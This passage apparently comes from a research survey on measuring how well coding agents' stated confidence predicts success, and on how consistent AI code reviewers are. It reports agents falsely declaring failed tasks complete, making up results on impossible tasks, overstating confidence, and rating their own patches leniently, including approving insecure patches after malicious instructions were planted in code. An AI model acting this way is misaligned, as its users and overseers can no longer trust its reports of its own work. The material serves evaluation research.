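Only the order of the confidence values affects AUROC. If agent A said 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 50%, its AUROC would still be 0.62, so the measure doesn't penalise overconfidence. The choice of tasks can also inflate AUROC. Adding 20 obviously impossible tasks, on which agent A fails and states 0%, would raise its AUROC to 0.72 without making it any better at judging ordinary patches.

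### Error rate against the share accepted

A user with limited time may accept only the patches in which the agent is most confident, and will want to know how many of those are wrong. To show this, a designer sorts the patches by confidence and plots the error rate for every share accepted:

error rate = failing patches accepted / all patches accepted

| Share accepted | Agent A | Agent B | Perfect ranking |
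|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 55% | 25% |
| 80% | 51% | 55% | 44% |
| 100% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

These figures assume that the user picks at random among patches with equal confidence. Accepting only the patches that agent A rated at 90% confidence lowers the error rate by ten percentage points, but 27 of the accepted patches still fail.

Researchers can make an agent look better by choosing the share after they see the results, so they should publish the whole curve or fix the share in advance. The curve also depends on coding ability, since an agent that passes more tasks starts from a lower error rate.

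Siddiq and colleagues instead report a single number, the share of all outputs that are wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. For agent A this is 27%. An agent could reduce it to zero by never stating a confidence above 79%.

### Why one number isn't enough

| Measure | Question it answers | Agent A | Agent B | How to get a flattering result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Do the stated probabilities match the pass rates? | 0.29 | 0 | Always state the overall pass rate |
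| Brier score | How accurate are the probabilities overall? | 0.322 | 0.2475 | Give up on hard tasks and state 0% |
| AUROC | Do passing patches get higher confidence than failing ones? | 0.62 | 0.5 | Include obviously impossible tasks |
| Error rate at 60% accepted | How many accepted patches are wrong? | 45% | 55% | Choose the share after seeing the results |

A benchmark should report at least one measure of calibration and one of discrimination, alongside the pass rate. ECE and AUROC are a reasonable pair. Agent B would win if the benchmark reported only ECE or only the Brier score.

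### Bins and small samples

An agent may state many different probabilities, so designers usually sort them into ranges, or bins, to calculate ECE. Ten bins of equal width are common. If the bins are too wide, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 50 tasks and 50% confidence on another 50, and passes 35 in each group. In a single bin, its average confidence and pass rate are both 70%, so its ECE is zero. If each group has its own bin, its ECE is 0.20.

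Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few tasks and its pass rate is noisy. ECE counts every gap between stated confidence and pass rate as an error, so chance alone makes it positive. A perfectly calibrated agent that states 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, on ten tasks each, has an expected ECE of about 0.10. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that this bias is worse for better-calibrated models. With 200 samples, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%.

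Language models also tend to repeat a few round numbers when they state their confidence. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's stated confidence on general-knowledge questions clusters on values such as 90, 95 and 100. Changing from 10 to 20 bins shifted its expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 13% in relative terms. If an agent uses only a few values, a benchmark can treat each value as its own bin. If it uses more, the benchmark can use bins with equal numbers of samples, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes have lower bias than bins of equal width.

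No choice of bins completely solves the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that no method can reliably estimate the squared calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions. *V-ECE* (2026) offers an alternative that fits a correction to the probabilities, then measures how much the correction helps on held-out data. A poor correction makes the estimate too low, but noise can't inflate it the way it inflates ordinary ECE.

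To check whether chance could explain an agent's ECE, designers can keep its stated probabilities and simulate results as if those probabilities were accurate. For agent A, this gives an average ECE of about 0.04, so chance is very unlikely to explain its actual ECE of 0.29. Designers should also publish their binning method and the raw pairs of confidence and result. The overall Brier score and AUROC can be calculated without bins.

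### Correcting confidence on held-out tasks

Agent A's overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence p into a corrected probability:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × p + b))

A program fits w and b to tasks with known results. Some researchers use the logarithm of the confidence instead of p. For agent A, w = 2.62 and b = −2.16 turn a stated confidence of 90% into 55% and 50% into 30%. If the agent behaves the same way on new tasks, its ECE falls from 0.29 to zero and its Brier score falls from 0.322 to 0.2325, which is better than agent B's.

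Platt scaling leaves the agent's AUROC at 0.62. The fitted curve rises throughout, so patches originally given 90% confidence still rank above those given 50%. Platt scaling can change the order only by reversing it, which helps only if the agent passes more often when it is less confident.

The tasks used to fit the curve must be separate from those used to score it. Spiess and colleagues fitted it on four-fifths of their data, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) kept all attempts at the same problem on the same side of the split. Keeping each project's tasks together would also make sense in a repository benchmark.

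Rescaling can give uninformative confidence a low ECE. In Spiess and colleagues' study, it reduced average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. If the original confidence carries no information, the fitted curve is nearly flat and gives every output roughly the overall pass rate, as agent B does. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse. After rescaling, the probabilities that models stated in words had skill scores of at most 0.02 on every dataset, and no measure of confidence gained skill on program repair.

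Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem at a much larger scale in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*. They used the model's internal confidence to predict which of 24.8 million code suggestions developers would accept. Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.301 to 0.092, but the skill score only rose to −0.015, slightly worse than always predicting the average acceptance rate. Adapting the curve to each user raised the score to 0.020. Developers can accept bad code and reject good code, so this is weak evidence about predicting test results, but it does show that ECE can fall a lot while confidence remains almost no help in predicting the outcome.

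A curve fitted on one kind of task may also fail on another. Siddiq and colleagues measured average ECEs of 0.16 to 0.41 on self-contained programs and about 0.70 to 0.73 on repository tasks. A correction fitted on self-contained programs would therefore probably be far too weak for repository tasks. Designers should report the agent's original confidence first and any rescaled version separately.

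### Calibration within groups of tasks

Good overall calibration can hide errors that cancel out between kinds of task. Suppose agent A's 100 tasks include 60 in Python and 40 in Rust. After Platt scaling, the results might look like this:

| Corrected confidence | Python tasks passed | Rust tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 28 of 40 (70%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| 30% | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

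The overall ECE is zero, yet a Rust developer who sees "55%" gets a working patch only a quarter of the time. Multicalibration requires stated probabilities to match pass rates within every chosen group, as well as overall. Groups may overlap, for example by language and by length. Campos and colleagues measure the error in group g as:

group error = Σ (n_gk / n_g) × (a_gk − c_gk)²

The symbols have the same meanings as before, but are computed over only the tasks in group g. The error is 0.015 for Python and 0.045 for Rust. Multicalibration limits this error for every group, with a looser limit for smaller groups.

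Campos and colleagues tested several correction methods on three open models that wrote short functions. They used the probabilities the models assigned to their own output and grouped the results by complexity, length and programming language. For Qwen3-Coder on a benchmark with 40 languages, the skill score was −0.243 without correction, 0.160 with Platt scaling and 0.317 with the best multicalibration method. The group error for Rust fell from 0.556 to 0.250 with Platt scaling and to 0.036 with multicalibration. The square roots of these errors give typical gaps of about 75, 50 and 19 percentage points.

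More detailed corrections don't always help. Another multicalibration method had a skill score of −0.122 on the same data, worse than Platt scaling. It corrects one combination of group and confidence level at a time, and some combinations contain too few examples to estimate a pass rate reliably. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks probably has enough data for only a few large groups, chosen in advance.

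Unlike a single Platt curve, a separate correction for each group can change how an agent's answers rank by confidence. If agent A's stated confidence of 55% were corrected to 70% for Python and 25% for Rust, its AUROC would rise from 0.62 to 0.71. A benchmark shouldn't credit the agent with this improvement, because it would come from the designer's knowledge of pass rates in each language.

### Confidence in the least certain token

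Researchers have also looked for better confidence measures to rescale. The simplest is the average probability that a language model assigns to the tokens it writes. But one wrong token can break a patch. If a model writes 39 tokens at 99% and one at 50%, because `>` and `>=` are equally likely, the average is still about 98%.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares such averages with measures that focus on the least certain tokens. Fourteen open models repaired bugs, fixed security flaws and responded to code review comments. The lowest single token probability worked best overall. On bug repair, where a fix counted as correct only if it exactly matched the developers' fix, this measure had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.07 after Platt scaling, and its values covered five to nine of the ten bins. The average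 token probability never covered more than three bins, and for five models it covered only one.

When confidence scores cover a wider range, users have more thresholds to choose from. CodeLlama-70B matched the developers' fix on 40.5% of the bugs, but its confidence, computed from conventional averages and then rescaled, never exceeded 44%. A user who wanted only repairs with a 70% chance of success would have received none. With the newer measures, the confidence scores were usable up to a threshold of 73%.

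For code review comments, a single Platt curve didn't calibrate confidence well, and ECE usually stayed above 0.14 for the strongest measure. Lin and colleagues then grouped similar examples automatically and fitted a separate curve to each group, which reduced CodeLlama-70B's ECE from 0.21 to 0.10. They seem to have chosen the settings for this method using the test results, so the improvement is probably overstated. The conventional averages ranked correct responses to review comments above incorrect ones more reliably than the lowest token probability did. Lin and colleagues suggest that a token can have a low probability because there are several good ways to write the code.

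It's unclear how well these measures would work for coding agents. Lin and colleagues had models revise one snippet in a single pass and judged the results by comparing text or running static checks, not hidden tests. An agent writes thousands of tokens while it explores a repository, and many of them have no bearing on whether its patch is correct. Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, so a benchmark that compares these models has to rely mainly on their stated confidence.

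## When and how to ask an agent for its confidence

The confidence an agent states depends heavily on how a benchmark asks for it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the model's chance of success on 100 tasks. The model solved 27% of them, but the average estimate ranged from 17% to 64% depending on when and how they asked.

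| Choice | Options | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before, during or after the work | An early estimate can prevent a wasted attempt, while a late one can take the patch into account |
| Who answers | The working agent or a fresh copy of the same model | The working agent has the full history of the attempt, while a fresh copy hasn't committed to an approach |
| Wording | A neutral question or an instruction to find bugs first | How hard the model looks for reasons to doubt the work |
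| Form of the answer | A probability or an act with a cost, such as declining the task | Whether the benchmark measures what the agent states or what it does |

### Four ways of asking about the same tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew their tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and had three models attempt them. A fresh copy of the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read the repository but not run any code, so it couldn't check the patch by testing it. They asked in four ways:

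- Before the work, the copy saw only the task description and the original code.
- During the work, it saw the run up to the 25%, 50% or 75% mark.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch and judged whether it was correct.
- In the bug-finding version, it saw the same patch but had to search for flaws before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
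| **Tasks solved** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, bug-finding | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE before / after / bug-finding | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 |
| AUROC before / after / bug-finding | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

Every model was overconfident in all three of these versions. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, but only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. The models would have had better Brier scores if they had always stated their overall pass rates. GPT's best score was 0.31, for example, but it would have scored 0.23 by always stating its pass rate of 35%.

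For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made afterwards, even though the earlier estimates used less information. But the 95% intervals are wide. GPT's AUROC interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch can distract the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, a copy of the model estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent would need to know the exact name of a Chromium setting and couldn't look it up. The estimate made after seeing a tidy patch was 82%, but the patch failed.

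An agent's confidence estimate can't depend on the patch if the agent gives it before starting work, so the agent can only rank tasks by recognising which ones are hard. That is useful for deciding which tasks to delegate, but it doesn't show that the agent can tell a good patch from a bad one. To test that, a benchmark needs both right and wrong attempts at the same task.

Cuadron and Gupta ran this kind of test with ten models as reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They paired wrong implementations from BOBA-Bench with correct ones that the same model had written for the same request, and asked the reviewers to accept or reject each without knowing which model wrote it. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41 to 58% of the correct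 ones. The best reviewer accepted correct code only 15 percentage points more often than wrong code, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.58.

### What an instruction to find bugs changes

Asking the reviewer to find bugs lowered every model's ECE, but raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. For example, one patch for Open Library, which turned out to be incorrect, added a field to the list that a search fetches. The neutral reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would drop the field from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

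But anything that lowers an overconfident agent's estimates will improve its calibration, even if the agent gets no better at spotting failures. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far confidence fell on successful and failed attempts:

| | Drop on successful attempts | Drop on failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
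| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the bug-finding wording made the reviewer more pessimistic about everything. Platt scaling of the neutral estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding wording. An error that small on 100 tasks suggests bucket collapse, with nearly all the corrected estimates close to 35%. For Gemini and Claude, estimates dropped more on failures, which suggests that looking for bugs gave the reviewer some real information, though neither difference was statistically significant. Anyone proposing a new wording should publish this comparison as well as the ECE.

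Combining the estimates has a similar trade-off. GPT gave two neutral estimates for each task, one before the work and one after it. Taking the lower of the two reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher one gave the best AUROC in the study, 0.68, but increased overconfidence.

### Could faulty tasks explain the overconfidence?

All these results rely on SWE-bench Pro's hidden tests, and OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. If those tests rejected correct patches, the agents were more successful than they appeared to be. Suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and that every attempt at them counted as a failure:

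| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Measured success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| True success if agents did equally well on broken and sound tasks | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| True success if every patch for a broken task was correct | 65% | 52% | 57% |

Even in the last row, the most favourable case for the agents, all three estimates are too high, though the gaps for GPT and Claude shrink to eight and four points. With only 100 tasks, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so only Gemini's gap is clearly too large to be chance. If 34 tasks were broken, the share that OpenAI's human reviewers found, Claude's gap would disappear.

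This extreme case is implausible because the agents would have to have solved all the broken tasks, when they solved at most half of the sound ones. The row above it is more realistic and leaves gaps of 23, 46 and 22 points. Weak tests that accept wrong patches would make the true gaps larger. Faulty tasks could therefore account for a substantial part of the measured overconfidence, but probably not most of it.

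They could also make confidence look less informative. If 15 of GPT's 65 failures were really correct, and the reviewer had been as confident in them as in the passing patches, its AUROC after the work would rise from 0.58 to about 0.60. If 30 were correct, it would rise to about 0.65.

### Asking during the work

Kaddour and colleagues found that their fresh copies became less confident as the work went on, which they call "cold feet". Between the 25% and 75% marks, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Confidence fell by similar amounts on successes and failures, so the decline did little to predict failure. GPT's ECE at the 75% mark was 0.19, lower than with bug-finding, because its average estimate had moved closer to the pass rate. Its AUROC was only 0.53.

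Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, questioned the working agent itself. They ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, up to a limit of 70, they asked the model for its chance of success. Again, every model was overconfident. But the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, while Kaddour and colleagues' copies of Claude Opus became less confident.

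The Sonnet models' estimates were most informative early on. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their ranking of tasks. It then rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and AUROC fell below its starting value. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after submitting than after their first tool call, and models that reasoned at length before answering had no advantage.

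The trends may be opposite because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues asked fresh copies. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. However, the two experiments also used different models, tasks and instructions. Barkan and colleagues told agents that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task, while Kaddour and colleagues told the copies to look for signs of confusion. A benchmark could isolate the effect of who answers by asking the working agent and a fresh copy the same question at the same point in the same run.

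An estimate taken 25% of the way through a run can't be used to stop a failing run early, because nobody knows where the 25% mark is until the run has ended. Asking after a fixed number of tool calls avoids this problem, but by the 50th call only the longer and often harder runs are still going. Barkan and colleagues kept each finished run's last estimate in the later averages, so that every step covered the same tasks. Repeated questions can also influence the agent's work, which the harness can prevent by copying the conversation, questioning the copy and then discarding it.

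Newer models may make different mistakes. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents label their progress at the end of each message while handling telecom support requests. Partway through a task, only 6 to 12% of the labels from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right, usually because the models named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were right 74 to 100% of the time at that point, but only 48 to 64% of the time once the work was finished. Their wrong labels on finished work always understated their progress. These results may not carry over to confidence in code, because the agents gave labels rather than probabilities and the tasks didn't involve repositories. The answer format also matters a lot. Under strict scoring, GPT-6 Astra got zero at every stage because it wrapped its labels in extra formatting.

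### Decisions that have a cost

An agent that states 90% confidence loses nothing if its answer is wrong. Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents act on their estimates by offering them contracts to solve short Python tasks. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. If p is the agent's chance of success, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so an agent maximises its expected profit by accepting only when p is above 50%.

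Each agent received nine contracts in a row and learned the result of each one it accepted. Half the tasks were solvable by every tested model, and half by none. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, so it earned more by being more cautious rather than by getting better at recognising which tasks it could solve.

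The agents' decisions were consistent with their stated odds of success. Barkan and colleagues could correctly predict nearly all of each model's decisions using a confidence threshold that they allowed to vary with the money it had already earned. The models were also risk-averse and turned down some bets they expected to win slightly more often than lose. Their main problem was that they overestimated their odds. However, each agent had to write its probability immediately before its decision, which may have made the two more consistent. Asking for the probability and the decision in separate runs would be a stronger test.

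A designer can estimate an agent's confidence without asking for a number by varying the penalty for failing a task. If success earns r and failure loses c, accepting the task has a positive expected gain only when the chance of success is greater than c / (r + c). With a $1 reward, this threshold is 50% for a $1 penalty, 75% for a $3 penalty and 90% for a $9 penalty. An agent that accepts at $3 but declines at $9 is behaving as if its chance of success were between 75% and 90%. A risk-averse agent would look less confident than it is.

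In longer tasks, agents often fail to act on what they have found. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered command-line tasks to make them impossible, for example by asking the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but in only 26 tasks did it formally give up for the right reason without making up a result. The team also adjusted the harness to encourage justified refusals. In a retail customer-service setting, the version tuned only on impossible tasks reduced success on new, solvable tasks from 59.4% to 28.1%. A benchmark that rewards agents for declining tasks must therefore include solvable ones.

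A benchmark also has to give the agent a way to decline, because submitting a patch is weak evidence of confidence when it is the only way to finish. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder they had no permission to edit. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent gathered enough evidence to know it was stuck, but in 33.5% it carried on until it ran out of steps. Adding a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. As in Gloaguen and colleagues' study, where agents were given permission to make no changes, agents were more willing to stop when the instructions presented stopping as acceptable.

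### Treating "done" as a statement of confidence

An agent usually reports whether it has finished, even when it isn't asked for its confidence. A report of "done" with no warnings is in effect a claim of high confidence. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it a "false success" when an agent reports a failed task as completed. In customer-service tasks for airlines and retailers, 45 to 48% of failures were false successes. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps, false successes made up 75.8% of the failures in which the agent recorded an explicit result. The AppWorld agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o, and neither benchmark involves repairing a repository.

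The rate also depends on the setting. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures were false successes. Advani cautions that this is a single domain with 15 such cases, so something other than the independent check may explain the low rate.

These figures show how often a failed task comes with a claim of success. A user who reads "done" needs the reverse, which is how often such claims are wrong. Zeng and colleagues provide this for models released in the second half of 2026, using a sample of 2,157 final reports from their chains of programming jobs:

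| | Failure rate, all jobs | Failure rate, jobs reported complete with no stated shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

A report of "done" from Claude Opus 5.5 is informative, though still wrong about a quarter of the time. From Grok 4.7, it says almost nothing. Across all nine models, agents made this claim for 73% of the jobs that passed and 52% of those that failed. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is half of one plus the difference between these rates:

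AUROC = (1 + 0.73 − 0.52) / 2 ≈ 0.61

That is about as good as the stated probabilities in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, although the models and tasks differ. Some of the 0.61 also comes from differences between models rather than from any one agent's judgment. A benchmark can calculate this score from reports it already collects and use it as a baseline that any added question about confidence should beat.

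Asking an agent for its confidence works only if the harness lets the agent report failure. Two of the four agent designs in AppWorld recorded "success" whenever they finished, so Advani had to leave them out. If a fresh copy of the model judges the work, hiding the working agent's closing message may also help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at detecting false successes of the language models Advani tested as judges, and its AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.64 when it couldn't see that message.

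### Handling missing answers and hidden signals

Agents sometimes give no usable probability. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) counts a missing or malformed answer as 50%. When an agent fails, the Brier score penalises a 50% prediction of success much less than a 90% one, so an overconfident agent could improve its score by not answering. It's better to repeat the question once, then report the share of missing answers separately.

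The fresh copy of the agent also needs a repository with the reference solution removed, including from the version history. Kaddour and colleagues let their copy search the history, where it might have found the solution.

Some researchers estimate an agent's confidence without asking for it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trains a simple classifier to predict success from a model's internal activity while it chooses its actions. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for most commercial models. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, by Almeida, Dasari and colleagues, instead estimates uncertainty at each step from signals available through a model's API, and has the agent try again when uncertainty is high. On SWE-rebench tasks, this raised the pass rate by up to 15.6 points but took 1.2 to 3 times as long. A benchmark should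 label such estimates separately from stated confidence, because they measure what an outside method can predict about an agent rather than what the agent would tell its user.

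## Measuring the consistency of critiques

Researchers don't agree on what makes a critique consistent. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, mean that a reviewer gives the same verdict each time it sees the same code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses "self-consistency" for written reasons that support the verdict, while Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, uses it for taking a majority vote over several answers. A benchmark that reports critique consistency should therefore say which property it measured. Designers can measure four:

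| What should agree | Measure |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on repeated reviews of the same patch | Flip rate: the share of repeat reviews that change the verdict |
| Verdicts when only names, order or the stated author change | Paired difference: the acceptance rate with the change minus the rate without it |
| A critique and the revision that follows it | The share of criticisms that the revision acts on |
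| Verdicts and hidden test results | True positive rate (wrong patches rejected) and false positive rate (correct patches rejected) |

Agreement with test results is really accuracy, but a benchmark needs it because a useless reviewer can be perfectly stable.

### Repeated reviews

To measure the flip rate, a designer has the reviewer judge each patch several times, in a new conversation each time. Some researchers instead report how many patches got the same verdict every time, a number that depends heavily on how many times each patch is reviewed. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of accepting a patch, two reviews will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but five reviews will include at least one disagreement 41% of the time.

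Verdicts can change even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model choose its most likely output every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge answers to general questions ten times at this setting. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the models. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. An average flip rate can also hide a few very unstable items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), each of two judges had a flip rate above 20% on eight of 29 tasks.

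Scores can be less stable than yes-or-no verdicts because they can change in more ways. In *VeeReview* (2026), an open model scored 19 pull requests three times each, and only five received the same overall score all three times.

A model can reach the same verdict on the same code for different reasons each time. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a security scanner, had models search the same code for vulnerabilities five times. Of the problems the models found that the company's scanner also reports, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the models' 161 other findings, 14% appeared in every run and half appeared once. Some of these could be real problems that the scanner missed, but a developer would see a different list after each run. A benchmark should therefore compare the individual criticisms as well as the verdicts.

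### Changes that shouldn't affect the verdict

A paired difference measures how much a reviewer's verdicts on the same code shift when one irrelevant detail changes. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models whether code was secure, crediting it to a principal security engineer in one version and a newly hired junior developer in the other. This shifted the models' verdicts by 18.4% on average. Cues that made the models more suspicious led them to flag more safe code as well as more vulnerable code, so their judgment didn't improve.

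*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that longer variable names and comments claiming authority made models more likely to accept code. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, adding a distraction to the prompt cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two test suites from 77.5% to 62.5%.

A paired difference can miss changes that cancel out. If renaming variables turns ten acceptances into rejections and ten rejections into acceptances, the difference is zero. Designers should also report the share of verdicts that changed and compare it with the flip rate, since some verdicts would have changed even without the renaming.

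### Self-attribution bias

Agents often review a patch in the same conversation in which they wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes them more lenient. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench tasks, then rated how likely the patches were to be correct in three settings:

- in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message
- in a follow-up, with the patch in the model's own earlier turn
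- in the same reply as the patch

Models rated the same patches higher when the patches were presented as the model's own earlier work. Ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones, so they were less useful for distinguishing the two. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up turn and 0.89 in the same reply. In one test with insecure patches, written after someone had planted malicious instructions in the code, the bias made models five times as likely to approve the patches.

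Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference to its ratings. In the security tests, average ratings with and without this statement typically differed by half a point or less on a ten-point scale. A benchmark that only adds "you wrote this" to its prompt would therefore miss most of the bias.

Tests that use fixed examples can miss bias in how agents review their own patches. To test reviewers cheaply, designers often insert the same set of patches into each reviewer's conversation as if the reviewer had written them. When Khullar and colleagues did this with another model's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both self-review settings. The bias seems to depend on the model having written the patch itself. A developer who relied on the fixed set would expect an AUROC of 0.99 but get 0.89 to 0.92 in real use. To detect the bias, a benchmark has to let each agent write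 its own patches, then have it review them both in the original conversation and in a new one.

The size of the effect may differ for current agents. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025 and wrote each patch in a single step. The AUROC of 0.99 is also far above the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues measured when fresh copies of a model judged patches, so the wrong patches here were probably easy to spot.

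### Consistent reviewers can be wrong

A reviewer that approves everything has a flip rate of zero and no paired differences, but it catches no errors. A less extreme reviewer can be almost as unhelpful. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95 of 100 correct patches and 85 of 100 wrong ones. It judges 110 of the 200 patches correctly, or 55%, while a coin flip would average 50%. It rejects 15% of the wrong patches (its true positive rate) and 5% of the correct ones (its false positive rate). A benchmark has to report both rates, because the low false positive rate alone would make this reviewer look excellent.

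Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 review 90 Django patches that had all passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. The team classed 55 of the patches as wrong, using stricter tests by Yu and colleagues and a later check of every label. At high effort, Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones (45%). When the team repeated 20 of these reviews, no verdict changed.

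For 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the bug report may not require what the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. In reviews where Opus seemed to rely on its memory of the official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others. Relying on memory may have led it to accept more wrong patches, but the patches in those reviews may also have been harder.

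A majority vote doesn't help if a reviewer keeps making the same mistake. Mahmud had three models review each piece of code five times. All five verdicts were the same for 93 to 94% of the pieces, and voting never improved accuracy.

### Matched pairs

The best protection against a misleadingly consistent reviewer is matched pairs, each with one correct and one wrong patch for the same request. The reviewer sees one patch at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the correct patch and rejects the wrong one. Approving everything scores zero, and flipping a coin scores 25% on average. The reviewer that accepts 95 correct patches and 85 wrong ones would get between 10 and 15 of 100 pairs right.

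Showing both patches together is usually easier for the reviewer, but it's less realistic and makes the order matter. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs when the two pieces of code swapped places.

Designers can build matched pairs from a passing and a failing attempt at the same request by the same model, which keeps the coding style similar. They can also remove a necessary part from a correct patch. Guo and colleagues built a review set with 37 official patches and 34 versions that each had a known missing piece. Planting small errors is easier, but those errors are also easier to spot. On the same 42 hardware designs, the 12 models in Mahmud's study missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 planted ones.

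Designers also need to check the labels on both halves of each pair. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an earlier study of short programs and found that the earlier study's code never ran the assertions in one set of tests. With the original scoring, six models seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs. After Farrag audited the programs and corrected disputed labels, this fell to 5.9%. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of programs, but many of the apparent false alarms were evidently justified.

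### Ten models review one another's code

Cuadron and Gupta used matched pairs to test whether one agent could catch another's mistakes in BOBA-Bench. Ten models each supplied 109 pairs, and each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations with authorship hidden. Reviewers could write and run tests before deciding. Seven models were lenient, accepting 77 to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models were strict and rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code.

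| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

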